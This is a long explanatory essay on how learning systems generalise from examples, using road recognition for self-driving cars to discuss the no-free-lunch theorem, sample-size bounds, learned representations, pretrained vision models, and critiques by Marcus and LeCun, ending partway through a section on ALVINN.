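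The average depends on giving all four rules the same weight. Wolpert's theorem similarly treats all target rules as equally likely, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption. If every rule is equally likely, the label of each new kind of ground is a coin toss, however many other kinds the learner has had examples of, so no learning method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who called this assumption the definition of a universe "in which learning is impossible".

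Wolpert thought that anyone who uses a method must either show that the world suits it or admit to having no formal justification, though he did not claim that all methods are equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert himself must justify the assumption that all rules are equally likely. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds of this kind.

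There is evidence that real data are far from random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that random data rarely compress. The chance that some program at least *k* bits shorter than a random string of bits can reproduce it is at most 2^(1 − *k*), which is less than one in 500,000 for *k* = 20. Yet they used trained networks to compress the labels of several real datasets far below their original size. The labels of a road dataset should compress too, since the annotators worked from a short written definition.

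A weaker result holds without the assumption of equal likelihood. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. No method is best for everything, so each needs some tendency that suits it to certain problems.

### Inductive bias

Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. It is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples, so it could lead a network to learn "road" instead of "snoad".

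*Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), uses papayas to show why a learner needs more than examples. A learner that memorises the papayas in its training data and classifies all others as "not tasty" makes no training errors, but in the book's example it is wrong about half of all new papayas. The standard remedy is to restrict the learner to a class of candidate rules before it gets any data. In one such class, each rule accepts a papaya if its colour and its softness each lie between two limits, the same form as the range rule for Rand's tables.

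NVIDIA's network had the kind of restriction that Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected to. The sliding grid in its early layers could not detect different patterns in different corners of the image.

But designers can also leave every rule available and make some of them more expensive. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias. In his main example, a program fits a curve *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + … to some points by making the following sum as small as possible:

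misfit to the points + Σⱼ *γ*ʲ *w*ⱼ²

Here *γ* is a number greater than 1, so the penalty is larger for higher powers of *x*. With *γ* = 2, the penalty on the weight for *x*¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on an equal weight for *x*. If the points lie on a straight line, the program fits a nearly straight line, although countless wiggly curves would also go through them. If the points follow a wiggly curve, it can still fit one. In Wilson's tests, a curve with powers up to 15 and a penalty of this kind did as well as or better than both a second-order curve and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on small and large datasets. The weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used to train their network on modular addition is also a soft bias.

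So a design need not permanently rule out any generalisation, though Dreyfus and Dreyfus assumed it must. Training can even supply a regularity that designers used to build in. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which have no sliding grid, can learn to treat shifted images more consistently than networks that have one. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for photographs generalised on tables of airline-delay and online-click data, which have no spatial structure. The preference for simple rules apparently extends beyond the problem the designer had in mind.

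A preference for simplicity helps a driving system learn "road" rather than "snoad", but it may also lead the system to learn "flat ground between the buildings" rather than "road". Dreyfus and Dreyfus could fairly reply that people's needs, not simplicity, determine which generalisation is right.

A driving network can learn about some of those needs indirectly. People steer away from ditches because they don't want to get hurt, and the recordings include that steering. Engineers can also measure whether a car crossed some ground or got stuck, without having to make it fear ditches. These substitutes work best in situations similar to ones the drivers or the car have already met. Whether a car should stay off wet concrete depends on what the builders want, and a network without relevant examples or instructions lacks that information. The claim that recognising roads requires needs and a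 body is therefore too strong, but it does identify information that photographs may lack.

### How many examples are enough

Once there is a fixed class of candidate rules, one can calculate how many examples a learner needs. Let *H* be a finite class that contains a correct rule, and let |*H*| be the number of rules in it. The learner may choose any rule that fits all its examples. To have a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of choosing one with an error rate of at most *ε*, it is enough to have *m* examples, where

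*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong in more than a share *ε* of cases. The chance that a particular bad rule fits *m* independent examples is at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all *m* examples is at most |*H*| · e^(−*εm*). Requiring this bound to be no more than *δ* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

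Suppose that each rule takes 100 bits to write down. That is enough for a range rule with five measurements, such as width and slope, if each upper and lower limit takes ten bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and ln |*H*| is 69.3. With *ε* = *δ* = 0.01, ln(1/*δ*) is 4.6, so

*m* ≥ 100 × (69.3 + 4.6) ≈ 7,400

About 7,400 examples are therefore enough to be 99% sure of learning a rule that is right at least 99% of the time. They can eliminate so many candidates because any given rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time has less than a one in 10³² chance of fitting them all.

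The formula does not include the number of roads in the world, so 7,400 examples would be enough even if there were infinitely many roads. This refutes the claim that no finite set of examples can teach a learner to sort an unlimited category, at least if a small error rate is acceptable. Longer rules require only about 69 more examples for each additional bit.

Real networks are much larger than this. The weights of NVIDIA's network take up about 8 million bits, so the formula would require about 555 million examples, and the engineers had at most 2.6 million images. For all programs of up to a billion bits, a class that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention, it would require about 69 billion examples. The assumption that the class contains a correct rule is also doubtful for roads. The Cityscapes annotators agreed with one another on only 96% of pixels, so no rule could match them all.

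Wilson argues that a slightly different result, also decades old, deals with both difficulties. Before any training, one gives every candidate rule a weight *P*, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of independent examples. No rule has to be perfect. The price is a larger number of examples. If all the 100-bit rules get equal weight, it takes about 370,000 examples to ensure that the true error is at most one percentage point above the training error.

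The weights need not be equal, which helps with large networks. Giving more weight to rules that compress into a small file tightens the bound for those rules, however many complicated rules the network could also have learned. For example, if NVIDIA's trained network could be compressed to 75,000 bits, then with 2.6 million independent images the bound would put its true error within about ten percentage points of its training error. (The actual images were a tenth of a second apart, so they were far from independent.) Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds this way even for models with billions of parameters.

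### Rare conditions and new distributions

Both bounds assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and even then they limit only the total error. If a car meets a certain kind of flooded lane in one frame out of every 100,000, a network could get that lane wrong every time and still stay within a 1% error rate, which allows 1,000 wrong frames in 100,000. A random sample of 7,400 frames would also have a 93% chance of not including the flooded lane.

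The difficult scenes that Xu and colleagues found in Waymo's logs made up only about 0.03% of the driving. A system that failed in all of them and made no other mistakes would be well within the 1% bound. Engineers can ask for a stricter bound, but with 100-bit rules, an error rate of one in 100,000 takes about 7.4 million examples. They can also give some errors more weight, since driving into deep water is much worse than mislabelling a strip of verge, but to do that they have to know which rare errors are dangerous.

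The bounds do not cover conditions that never occur in the training distribution. In a distribution without snow, "road" and "snoad" both have an error rate of zero. The mathematics limits the guarantee to cases in which the rival rules agree, or nearly always agree, which leaves Goodman's riddle unsolved. The guarantee no longer applies when a car moves to a new country, as happened with the German-trained network in India.

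A network that drives onto a snowy pavement may have learned its original problem perfectly and failed because the scene came from outside the distribution it learned on. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish such test cases from problems that a learner cannot learn well. The no-free-lunch theorem is about such problems, so it is the wrong explanation for failures like the network's.

### Learning a rule without knowing it

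A learner might also arrive at the exact rule, including how it applies to snow. Achille and Soatto, whose paper also circulated as *On Binding Objects to Symbols*, say that a learner has "understood" a concept if, after some finite number of examples, it settles permanently on a correct rule. They draw on E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 described a simple learner that does this for any class of rules that a program can list. It always picks the first rule on the list that fits all the examples so far.

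Suppose the list begins with "grey ground", "flat ground" and "flat, firm ground", and the third rule is correct. The learner starts with "grey ground". A red-brick street labelled as road eliminates that rule, and a pond labelled as non-road eliminates "flat ground". The learner then has the correct rule and never changes it. If the correct rule is number *N* on the list, the learner reaches it after at most *N* − 1 changes, provided that examples eliminating the wrong rules before it eventually appear. This method couldn't be used for driving because the list would be far too long, and Achille and Soatto themselves call it "utterly useless in practice". But it proves that a finite set of examples can be enough to find a rule that applies to an unlimited number of cases.

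But the learner cannot tell when it has reached a correct rule. After the pond, its record is the same as that of a learner whose rule will fail on a later example. Achille and Soatto give the example of a machine that is given some digits of π and then produces more. However many it gets right, the next could be wrong. They conclude that an outside observer generally has to keep testing, and can treat the machine as understanding a concept only until it fails a test.

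The kind of examples matters as well as the number. Suppose the correct rule is "multiples of 6" and the learner sees only numbers that belong, such as 6, 12 and 18. The rule "any whole number" also fits them all. If the learner tries that rule before the correct one, it will never give it up, though learning that 7 does not belong would eliminate it. A bias towards narrow rules would also help here, but Achille and Soatto cite a proof by Gold that for some classes of rules, a badly chosen sequence of positive examples can mislead any learner. Recordings of careful driving have a similar weakness, because they mostly show ground that people chose to drive on.

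A learner that can choose its own examples may need far fewer. In twenty questions, each good question halves the number of possible answers, so twenty of them can distinguish about a million. At that rate, 100 questions would pick out one 100-bit rule, although there may be no real piece of ground that splits the remaining candidates in half. Achille and Soatto emphasise a related advantage of sensors that can move. A camera that goes around an obstacle can record what is behind it, while a fixed camera may never be able to. They argue that a system with a movable sensor can identify physical objects in finite time, though again no one would know when it had done so.

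The researchers admit that the simplified models of learning in their proofs may look like cartoons. It is also hard to know whether a person has grasped a concept. A driving examiner cannot inspect a candidate's concept of a road and has to rely on a test that lasts less than an hour. Looking inside a network can add to the evidence from tests, as it did for modular addition, but nobody yet has a formula for "road" to look for.

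Testing can still put an upper limit on a network's error rate with high confidence, though not with certainty. A network that has finished training is a single candidate rule, so |*H*| = 1 and the sample formula reduces to *m* ≥ (1/*ε*) ln(1/*δ*). About 460,000 independent tests without an error would justify 99% confidence that the network is wrong in no more than one case in 100,000. This bound applies only to roads and weather like those in the tests.

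## How learned representations reach unseen cases

A network trained on city streets can correctly label a gravel track as a road, even if none of its training images showed one. Its layers turn each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and the final layer uses only that list to choose a label. Two photographs with very different pixels can have almost the same list, so the network can give them the same label.

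A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. ResNet-18, a common image network, represents an image as a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Distances and directions work the same way in that space as on paper, though nobody can picture it.

### How training arranges the points

Let *z* be the representation of an image. To decide whether the image shows a road, the final layer computes

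score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

and turns the score into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. The points where the score is zero form a boundary, with "road" on one side and "not road" on the other. Let *y* be 1 if the annotators called the image a road and 0 if they did not. With the error measure that engineers usually use for labels, the error changes with the position of the point as follows:

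∂*E*/∂*z* = (*p* − *y*) · *w*

When an image shows a road, *p* − *y* is negative, so lowering the error moves the image's point in the direction of *w*, while the points for other images move the opposite way. After many corrections, the points for images with the same correct answer tend to lie close together, with a gap between them and the rest.

The network uses the same weights for every image. When backpropagation changes those weights to move the point that represents one cobbled lane, the points for other cobbled lanes move too, including lanes that nobody has photographed. Training can therefore improve the answer for an unseen case, but it can also move the points for things that merely resemble lanes.

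In this picture a category is a region of the space. López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, contrasts this with the idea that a network learns a typical example of each category. He adds that several units in a network often learn slightly different versions of the same category. A typical door activates nearly all the door units and a borderline one activates only some, so the edge of the region is blurred. That suits "road" rather well, since people's use of the word also has blurred edges.

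López-Rubio also discusses networks that learned to generate realistic scenes. Researchers found units in these networks that corresponded to objects nobody had labelled. Activating the door units could add a door to a building, but often did not add one to the sky. The networks had apparently learned where doors belong as well as what they look like.

### A gravel track and a canal

Suppose that a very small network describes the ground ahead with only two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the smoothness of the surface, *s*, and the other is its continuity, *c*, meaning how far it runs ahead without a break. After training on four scenes, the network uses the rule

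score = *s* + 2*c* − 1.8

and answers "road" when the score is above zero. The values in the table are invented.

| Scene | In training? | *s* | *c* | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Road |
| Cobbled lane | Yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Road |
| Lawn | Yes | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.70 | Not road |
| Ploughed field | Yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | −1.00 | Not road |
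| Gravel track | No | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Road (correct) |
| Canal | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | Road (wrong) |

The gravel track is rougher than either road in the training scenes, but it extends as far ahead as the cobbled lane does, so the system places it on the road side of the boundary without needing a rule for gravel.

The canal is smooth and continuous, and it scores higher than any real road in the table. It is also only 0.07 from the city street, while the gravel track is 0.10 from the cobbled lane. So neither a high score nor a short distance to a training example guarantees that the network was trained on that kind of case.

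Adjusting the boundary would not help much, because a newly surfaced motorway could have the same two numbers as the canal. If the representation also had a third number for water, *m*, and the rule were *s* + 2*c* − 2*m* − 1.8, the canal would score −0.95 with *m* at 1. A city street after a shower, with *m* at 0.3, would still score 0.30 and count as a road. But the network's existing category, like "snoad", fits every training example. None of the four training scenes contained water, so no correction during training would have pushed the network towards measuring it.

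A real network has hundreds of such numbers, and no one chooses what each one measures. A mistake this crude is therefore less likely, but the remaining mistakes are harder to foresee.

### What large-scale pretraining adds

The obvious remedy is to train on far more varied pictures, including canals. But labelling by hand is slow, so developers often begin with pretraining, in which a network learns from a huge general collection before they adapt it to a particular job.

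#### Image features without labels

The DINO networks learn from photographs alone. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) explains the method, which engineers call self-supervised because the pictures supply their own training signal. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process different views of the same photograph. The student has to match the teacher's output even when it receives only a small crop and the teacher receives a large one. Backpropagation corrects the student's weights, *θ*ₛ, while the teacher's weights, *θ*ₜ, follow slowly as a running average:

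*θ*ₜ ← *m θ*ₜ + (1 − *m*) *θ*ₛ

where *m* is now a number slightly less than 1. If the crop contains two wheel ruts and the larger view contains a whole farm track, the student does better when its output for the ruts reflects what usually surrounds ruts. Training can thus produce a representation of tracks without anyone naming them.

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learned from 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of image networks on ultrasound scans. The original version has 7 billion weights, and Meta used it to train smaller ones, some with fewer than 100 million. Siméoni (2025) reports in *DINOv3* that the model beats specialised systems on a range of tasks without further training of the network itself.

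The network divides an image into small patches and represents each one separately. After very long training, these representations became too alike, which makes it harder to find the edge of a road. Gram anchoring counters this by comparing every patch in an image with every other and keeping the resulting table of similarities close to the table from an earlier, more stable version of the network. A patch of track can then stay distinct from the verge beside it.

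These features have no names, so an engineer still has to train a small classifier on labelled roads. But the features probably already distinguish water from asphalt, so a few labelled canals might be enough to teach the classifier the difference, whereas the two-number network would have needed a new representation.

#### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI's researchers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), links pictures to words. They trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet with accompanying text. One network maps images and another maps text to points in a shared space, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) explains. Training moves each picture's point closer to the point for its own caption and further from the points for other pictures' captions.

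The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point the same way. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, the probability that the caption belongs to the picture is

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/*τ*)

where the sum runs over all the captions on offer and a small *τ* exaggerates the differences. Suppose that a new photograph has similarities of 0.30 to "a dirt road", 0.27 to "a canal" and 0.22 to "a ploughed field". With *τ* = 0.01, the probability of "a dirt road" is about 95%.

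Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the system gets no labelled examples for that particular test. The система may well have seen captioned pictures of dirt roads in training, though, so the term overstates how unfamiliar the test is. OpenAI's team found CLIP much more robust than equally accurate networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 labelled categories.

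#### Making "dirt road" select pixels

A caption applies to a whole picture, but a self-driving car has to locate the road within it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that takes a short noun phrase and marks everything in an image that matches it.

For "dirt road", one part of the system represents the phrase and another represents the image. A fusion stage then uses attention to adjust the image's representation in the light of the phrase, so the same patch of brown ground can have different values when the prompt is "dirt road" and when it is "puddle". A separate component estimates whether the image contains a dirt road at all. Other components propose particular regions, and each region gets a final score:

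score = P(a dirt road is present) × P(this region matches, if one is present)

If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the region scores 0.72. If the chance that a dirt road is present is only 0.1, the same region scores 0.08, even if it looks like a dirt road up close. The system also labels each pixel as matching the phrase or not.

This works in a new scene only if the trained system gives the phrase a useful position, places the pixels of the new track near it, and places similar-looking ground farther away. To help the system tell lookalikes apart, Carion and colleagues added "hard negatives", phrases that it is likely to match to a picture by mistake. For a picture of a dry riverbed, "dirt road" would be a good hard negative. Their high-quality training set has 5.2 million images and 4 million different phrases. People and AI models checked the labels, and the team used a Wikidata-based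 catalogue of 22.4 million entries to find rare things to include.

SAM 3 scored 48.8 out of 100 on LVIS, an established test with many object categories, without training on LVIS examples. The best earlier system scored 38.5. This is a large improvement, but SAM 3 still missed or badly outlined many objects.

Carion and colleagues acknowledge that phrases are ambiguous. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame. They had three experts annotate the test images and accepted more than one reading. "Dirt road" is similarly ambiguous where the ruts fade into grass. A more serious problem for driving is that the phrase selects ground that looks like a dirt road, whether or not a vehicle can cross it. SAM 3 would need help from a language model to handle "ground that a loaded van can cross tonight", because that is not a simple noun phrase. Even then, the answer may depend on facts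 that are not in the picture.

### Interpolation or extrapolation

Sceptics sometimes grant all this but say that a network only interpolates, filling in gaps between its training examples, and that a really new road would require extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested the claim using a standard geometric definition. A new point *x* counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of the training points:

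*x* = *λ*₁*x*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*x*ₙ, with every *λ* at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

On paper, these averages fill the inside of a rubber band stretched around the points. Mathematicians call this shape the convex hull.

In high dimensions, almost no new cases fall inside the region enclosed by the training examples (their convex hull). For points scattered evenly in a ball of *d* dimensions, the number of examples needed before a new point is likely to fall inside grows roughly as 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. With 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

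Test images also tend to fall outside the convex hull of the training images in a network's learned representation. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number representations from a trained ResNet-18 and kept a random subset of the numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of ImageNet's test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. So if "interpolation" means staying inside the hull, successful image networks extrapolate nearly all the time.

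*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images often vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so they lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection by showing that even new points along a single curve usually fall outside the hull if the curve bends through many dimensions. For example, if all the training points lie on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside the polygon they form, even if it is halfway between two neighbours.

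That new point is extrapolation by the definition, but most people would say that it lies between its neighbours. The result therefore refutes the claim that networks work only inside the hull of their data, but not the looser claim that they work only near their data.

The hull is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the table of invented scenes, the gravel track and the canal are both outside the hull of the four training scenes, but the network classifies only one of them correctly. A garden path with *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.7 would be inside the hull and score 0.2, so the network would classify it as a road, although it is too narrow for a car. Balestriero and colleagues likewise conclude that the definition does not indicate how well a system generalises, and they hope for a better one. Meanwhile, it is more useful to measure how accuracy changes as training examples become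 rarer or less like the test cases.

### How accuracy follows the training data

#### Common and rare concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how a concept's rarity in training data affects model performance. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 tests and counted how often each occurred in five training collections, the largest with 400 million captioned images. In the main analysis, an image counted only if the concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures from text.

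Performance rose in a straight line as the number of examples grew by multiples:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of training images with the concept)

If going from 100 images to 1,000 adds ten percentage points, for instance, the next ten points require 10,000 images and the ten after that require 100,000. The pattern held when the team removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

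More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections, relative to the collections' size. Udandarao and colleagues picked 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the worm snake, and made a test of 130,000 images called "Let It Wag!" All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

Some of that drop may come from difficulty rather than rarity, since many people could not identify a worm snake either. The gap also seemed to narrow for larger models, among which each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. The line is still a reason to doubt that collecting more of the same web data will soon cover every odd road surface. It is less discouraging for surfaces that somebody has thought of, because a company that searches for pictures of flooded lanes, as the SAM 3 team did for rare phrases, can go from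 100 to 1,000 with modest effort.

#### Removing similar pictures and whole styles

Counting training examples doesn't show how similar they are to the test pictures. CLIP does well on sketches of ImageNet objects, but its training data might have included almost the same sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* and found that about 3% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in the web collection LAION-400M. A CLIP model got up to 69% of sketches right when the collection contained a duplicate, but only 35% when it contained nothing similar.

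They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A new model trained on the rest was 44.8% accurate on sketches, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on everything. They would have expected about 14% from a network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Close matches in the training data therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

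But the new model had still learned from other sketches. Pruning might have removed the sketches most like a particular dog and left those of cats and chairs. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the earlier, pruned collections, or around 11 million images, were still drawings, paintings or other "renditions".

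This time they removed renditions from the training data altogether. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to assemble a collection of 57 million photographs. They compared a CLIP model trained on these photographs with models trained on equally large collections that included renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from each test set.

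| Training collection (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Leaving renditions out of training cut accuracy on them by more than half, although the model did as well as the others on photographs. The proportion lost was about the same for collections of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. The team says this directly challenges the 2023 paper, whose five authors all worked on the new one too.

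Even so, 17.8% is far better than guessing. The classifier was imperfect, so a few per cent of the images it labelled as photographs may have been something else, which could have raised the score slightly. Photographs also helped indirectly, because models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score.

If the results of these tests extend to roads, a network that has learned from several unpaved surfaces should recognize a gravel track that wasn't in its training data. A network trained without any pictures of snow should do much worse on snowy roads, but adding a modest number of them might improve its performance a lot.

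### New combinations of familiar features

Many unfamiliar roads combine familiar features. A network may have been trained on images of gravel roads in towns and asphalt roads in forests, but not gravel roads in forests. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examines when a network can handle such new combinations.

In one study, networks were trained on simple pictures in which two features, such as shape and colour, could each take *n* values, giving *n*² combinations. Each value appeared in only *k* of the training combinations, so with *n* = 10 and *k* = 2, a network would train on 20 combinations and be tested on the other 80. Networks did better on unseen combinations when the training set included more values and more combinations, but not when it only added images of the same combinations.

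With enough variety, the networks' representations became additive, meaning that the list of numbers for a combination was the sum of one list for each feature. An additive representation can supply the missing case:

gravel in a forest = gravel in a town + asphalt in a forest − asphalt in a town

If the three known scenes are at (1, 1), (4, 4) and (4, 1), the unseen one is at (1, 1) + (4, 4) − (4, 1) = (1, 4). Uselis and colleagues proved that, when representations add up in this way, two combinations for each value are enough to get all the others right. With less variety, the networks relied on misleading features or learned representations that did not add up.

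Large pretrained networks, including versions of DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. To favor the models, the researchers chose the version of each that scored best on the test itself, so performance in ordinary use may be worse. Web collections also leave out many combinations. LAION-400M, for example, has few or no captions about tiny seats or melted apples.

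This is encouraging for gravel in a forest, where the right answer stays the same when the parts change places. A flooded lane is less straightforward, because a network can recognise the parts of a new scene without knowing what to do about the combination. It might correctly recognise both "lane" and "deep water" and still need to learn that the water overrides the lane.

### Marcus on edge cases

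The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* that unusual situations, or edge cases, are the main obstacle to driverless cars. He wrote the essay in 2023, days after California regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock across San Francisco, and quoted at length from an interview he gave in 2016.

He argues, roughly, that more data will never be enough, because nobody can list all the strange things that happen on roads and something new will always come up. In his view, machine learning does well only when a new situation resembles the training data, because the systems are "just memorizing things". People can reason instead. A driver who has rarely met a parade can work out that many people are in the way and that it would be best to wait.

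Marcus is right that nobody can list every case an open-ended category covers, and experiments with CLIP support his view that performance depends on similarity to the training data. Accuracy on sketches fell from 69% to 35% as the closest training image became less similar to the test image, and accuracy on renditions more than halved when the training data lacked that whole style. The results on rare concepts also suggest that, with ordinary data collection, each further gain will require many times more data than the last.

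These networks do more than memorise, however. A model that had only memorised could not have got 45% of sketches right when trained without the images most like them, or done better than chance on unseen combinations. What these networks learn carries over to new cases, but less reliably the more those cases differ from the training data. This decline is enough to support Marcus's warning about safety, even without his stronger claim about how the networks work.

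In 2016 Marcus gave snow and rain as examples of conditions that confuse driverless cars, and in 2023 he conceded that they were no longer quite as much of a problem. An edge case can stop being one once engineers have enough examples of it. Marcus can fairly reply that those examples don't help with the next surprise. But a car does not always have to identify a surprise to respond to it. It could stop for a parade because the street ahead is full of people, even if it has no category for parades.

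Most of this evidence comes from web pictures, not from driving. A robotaxi company can search its own logs for difficult scenes, as Waymo's researchers did, so rare cases can be more common in its training data than on the street. But a driving error can put someone in a canal, which makes it more serious than mislabeling a picture of a worm snake.

### LeCun on what is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thinks more examples will not be enough. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, describes his alternative. LeCun has a stake in the answer because he is executive chairman of the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

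He describes the long tail much as Marcus does, but in language models. Developers pay experts to supply good answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite. A system that seemed very clever can then fail on something basic because its training did not include that version of the question. This is compatible with the 2021 paper on extrapolation that he co-wrote. Inputs to a network normally fall outside the convex hull of its training data, often without causing harm, but it is a problem when an input is far from anything useful in that data.

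LeCun would have systems learn to predict what happens next. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, in his view, because most of the detail is not predictable from what came before. Nobody can say where each ripple on a canal will be in two seconds. Scientists deal with this by ignoring what they cannot predict, as when they relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking the molecules. His proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), does something similar. An encoder *E* turns observations into representations, and a predictor *P* works only with those. If *x* is the scene now, *a* an action and *y* the scene afterwards, training reduces

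‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The system can reach zero prediction error without learning anything useful if its encoder gives the same output for every scene. LeCun identifies preventing this "collapse" as the main difficulty.

A system that can predict the results of actions has what LeCun calls a world model. It can plan by predicting where each possible action leads and choosing a sequence that ends in the desired state. He thinks people plan this way when they face a new situation. He thinks a pure language model cannot, because it produces its answer word by word without a search. He grants that some newer systems search by generating many answers and picking the best, but he calls this primitive.

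In driving, the proposal addresses a weakness of the two-number network, which could only measure how closely a canal resembled a road. A car with a good world model could predict that it would sink, and could reject a plan to drive onto the canal even if the canal looked exactly like a street.

But a world model is itself a trained network, and if nothing in its data ever sank, it has no better grounds for predicting that a car will. LeCun hopes that pretraining on many sources will supply such general knowledge, though he does not expect any system to be good at everything. He cites the no-free-lunch theorems and says that human intelligence is specialised too. He also thinks that machines should estimate how reliable their predictions are and learn by testing the uncertain ones, as infants do when they throw toys from a high chair to watch them fall. A car cannot safely learn about canals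 that way, because driving into one could destroy it.

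## Three systems that learned to find unmarked roads

Engineers built vehicles that could follow roads without painted lines long before anyone trained a network on 400 million captioned pictures. ALVINN, at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer by copying a person. Stanley, which won a desert race in 2005, used lasers to find ground it could cross and then learned the colour of that ground. PilotNet, as NVIDIA later named the steering network it tested in New Jersey, learned from human steering like ALVINN, but with far more data. People gave each system a different part of the concept "road", and the system learned the rest.

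### ALVINN

In *ALVINN* (1989), the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. The network received a camera image of only 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser grid of distances measured by laser, and one number indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These inputs fed 29 intermediate ("hidden") units, which fed 45 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

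Pomerleau trained the first version of ALVINN on artificial roads rather than on a human's driving, because he thought it would be too hard to photograph enough real ones. He wrote a program that drew the roads and trained the network on 1,200 of them. The network then steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. The university's best conventional program had recently driven the same path with similar accuracy at twice the speed, but it had taken months to develop. ALVINN took half an hour to train once the artificial roads were ready.

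Pomerleau also examined the network's weights and found that the roles of the hidden units depended on the training pictures. When all the artificial roads had the same width, a typical hidden unit responded to a whole road in one, two or three particular positions, which is fairly close to a list of stored positions. When the widths varied a lot, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of a road, and the network had to combine its output with that of units for the right edge to find the middle. This is closer to a rule, because a few edge detectors can cover roads of many widths. Pomerleau inferred these roles from diagrams of the weights and did not test them by removing units.

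#### Five minutes with a driver

Training on artificial pictures caused trouble in real driving. For example, a network trained on gentle curves performed poorly on a sharp one. Pomerleau therefore had the network learn while a person drove, as *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains. This version used only the camera and had 960 inputs, five hidden units and 30 steering units. It had about 5,000 weights, a fiftieth as many as PilotNet.

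The network had to produce a hump of activity centred on the direction in which the person was steering. The target for steering unit *i* was

*x*ᵢ = e^(−*d*ᵢ²/10)

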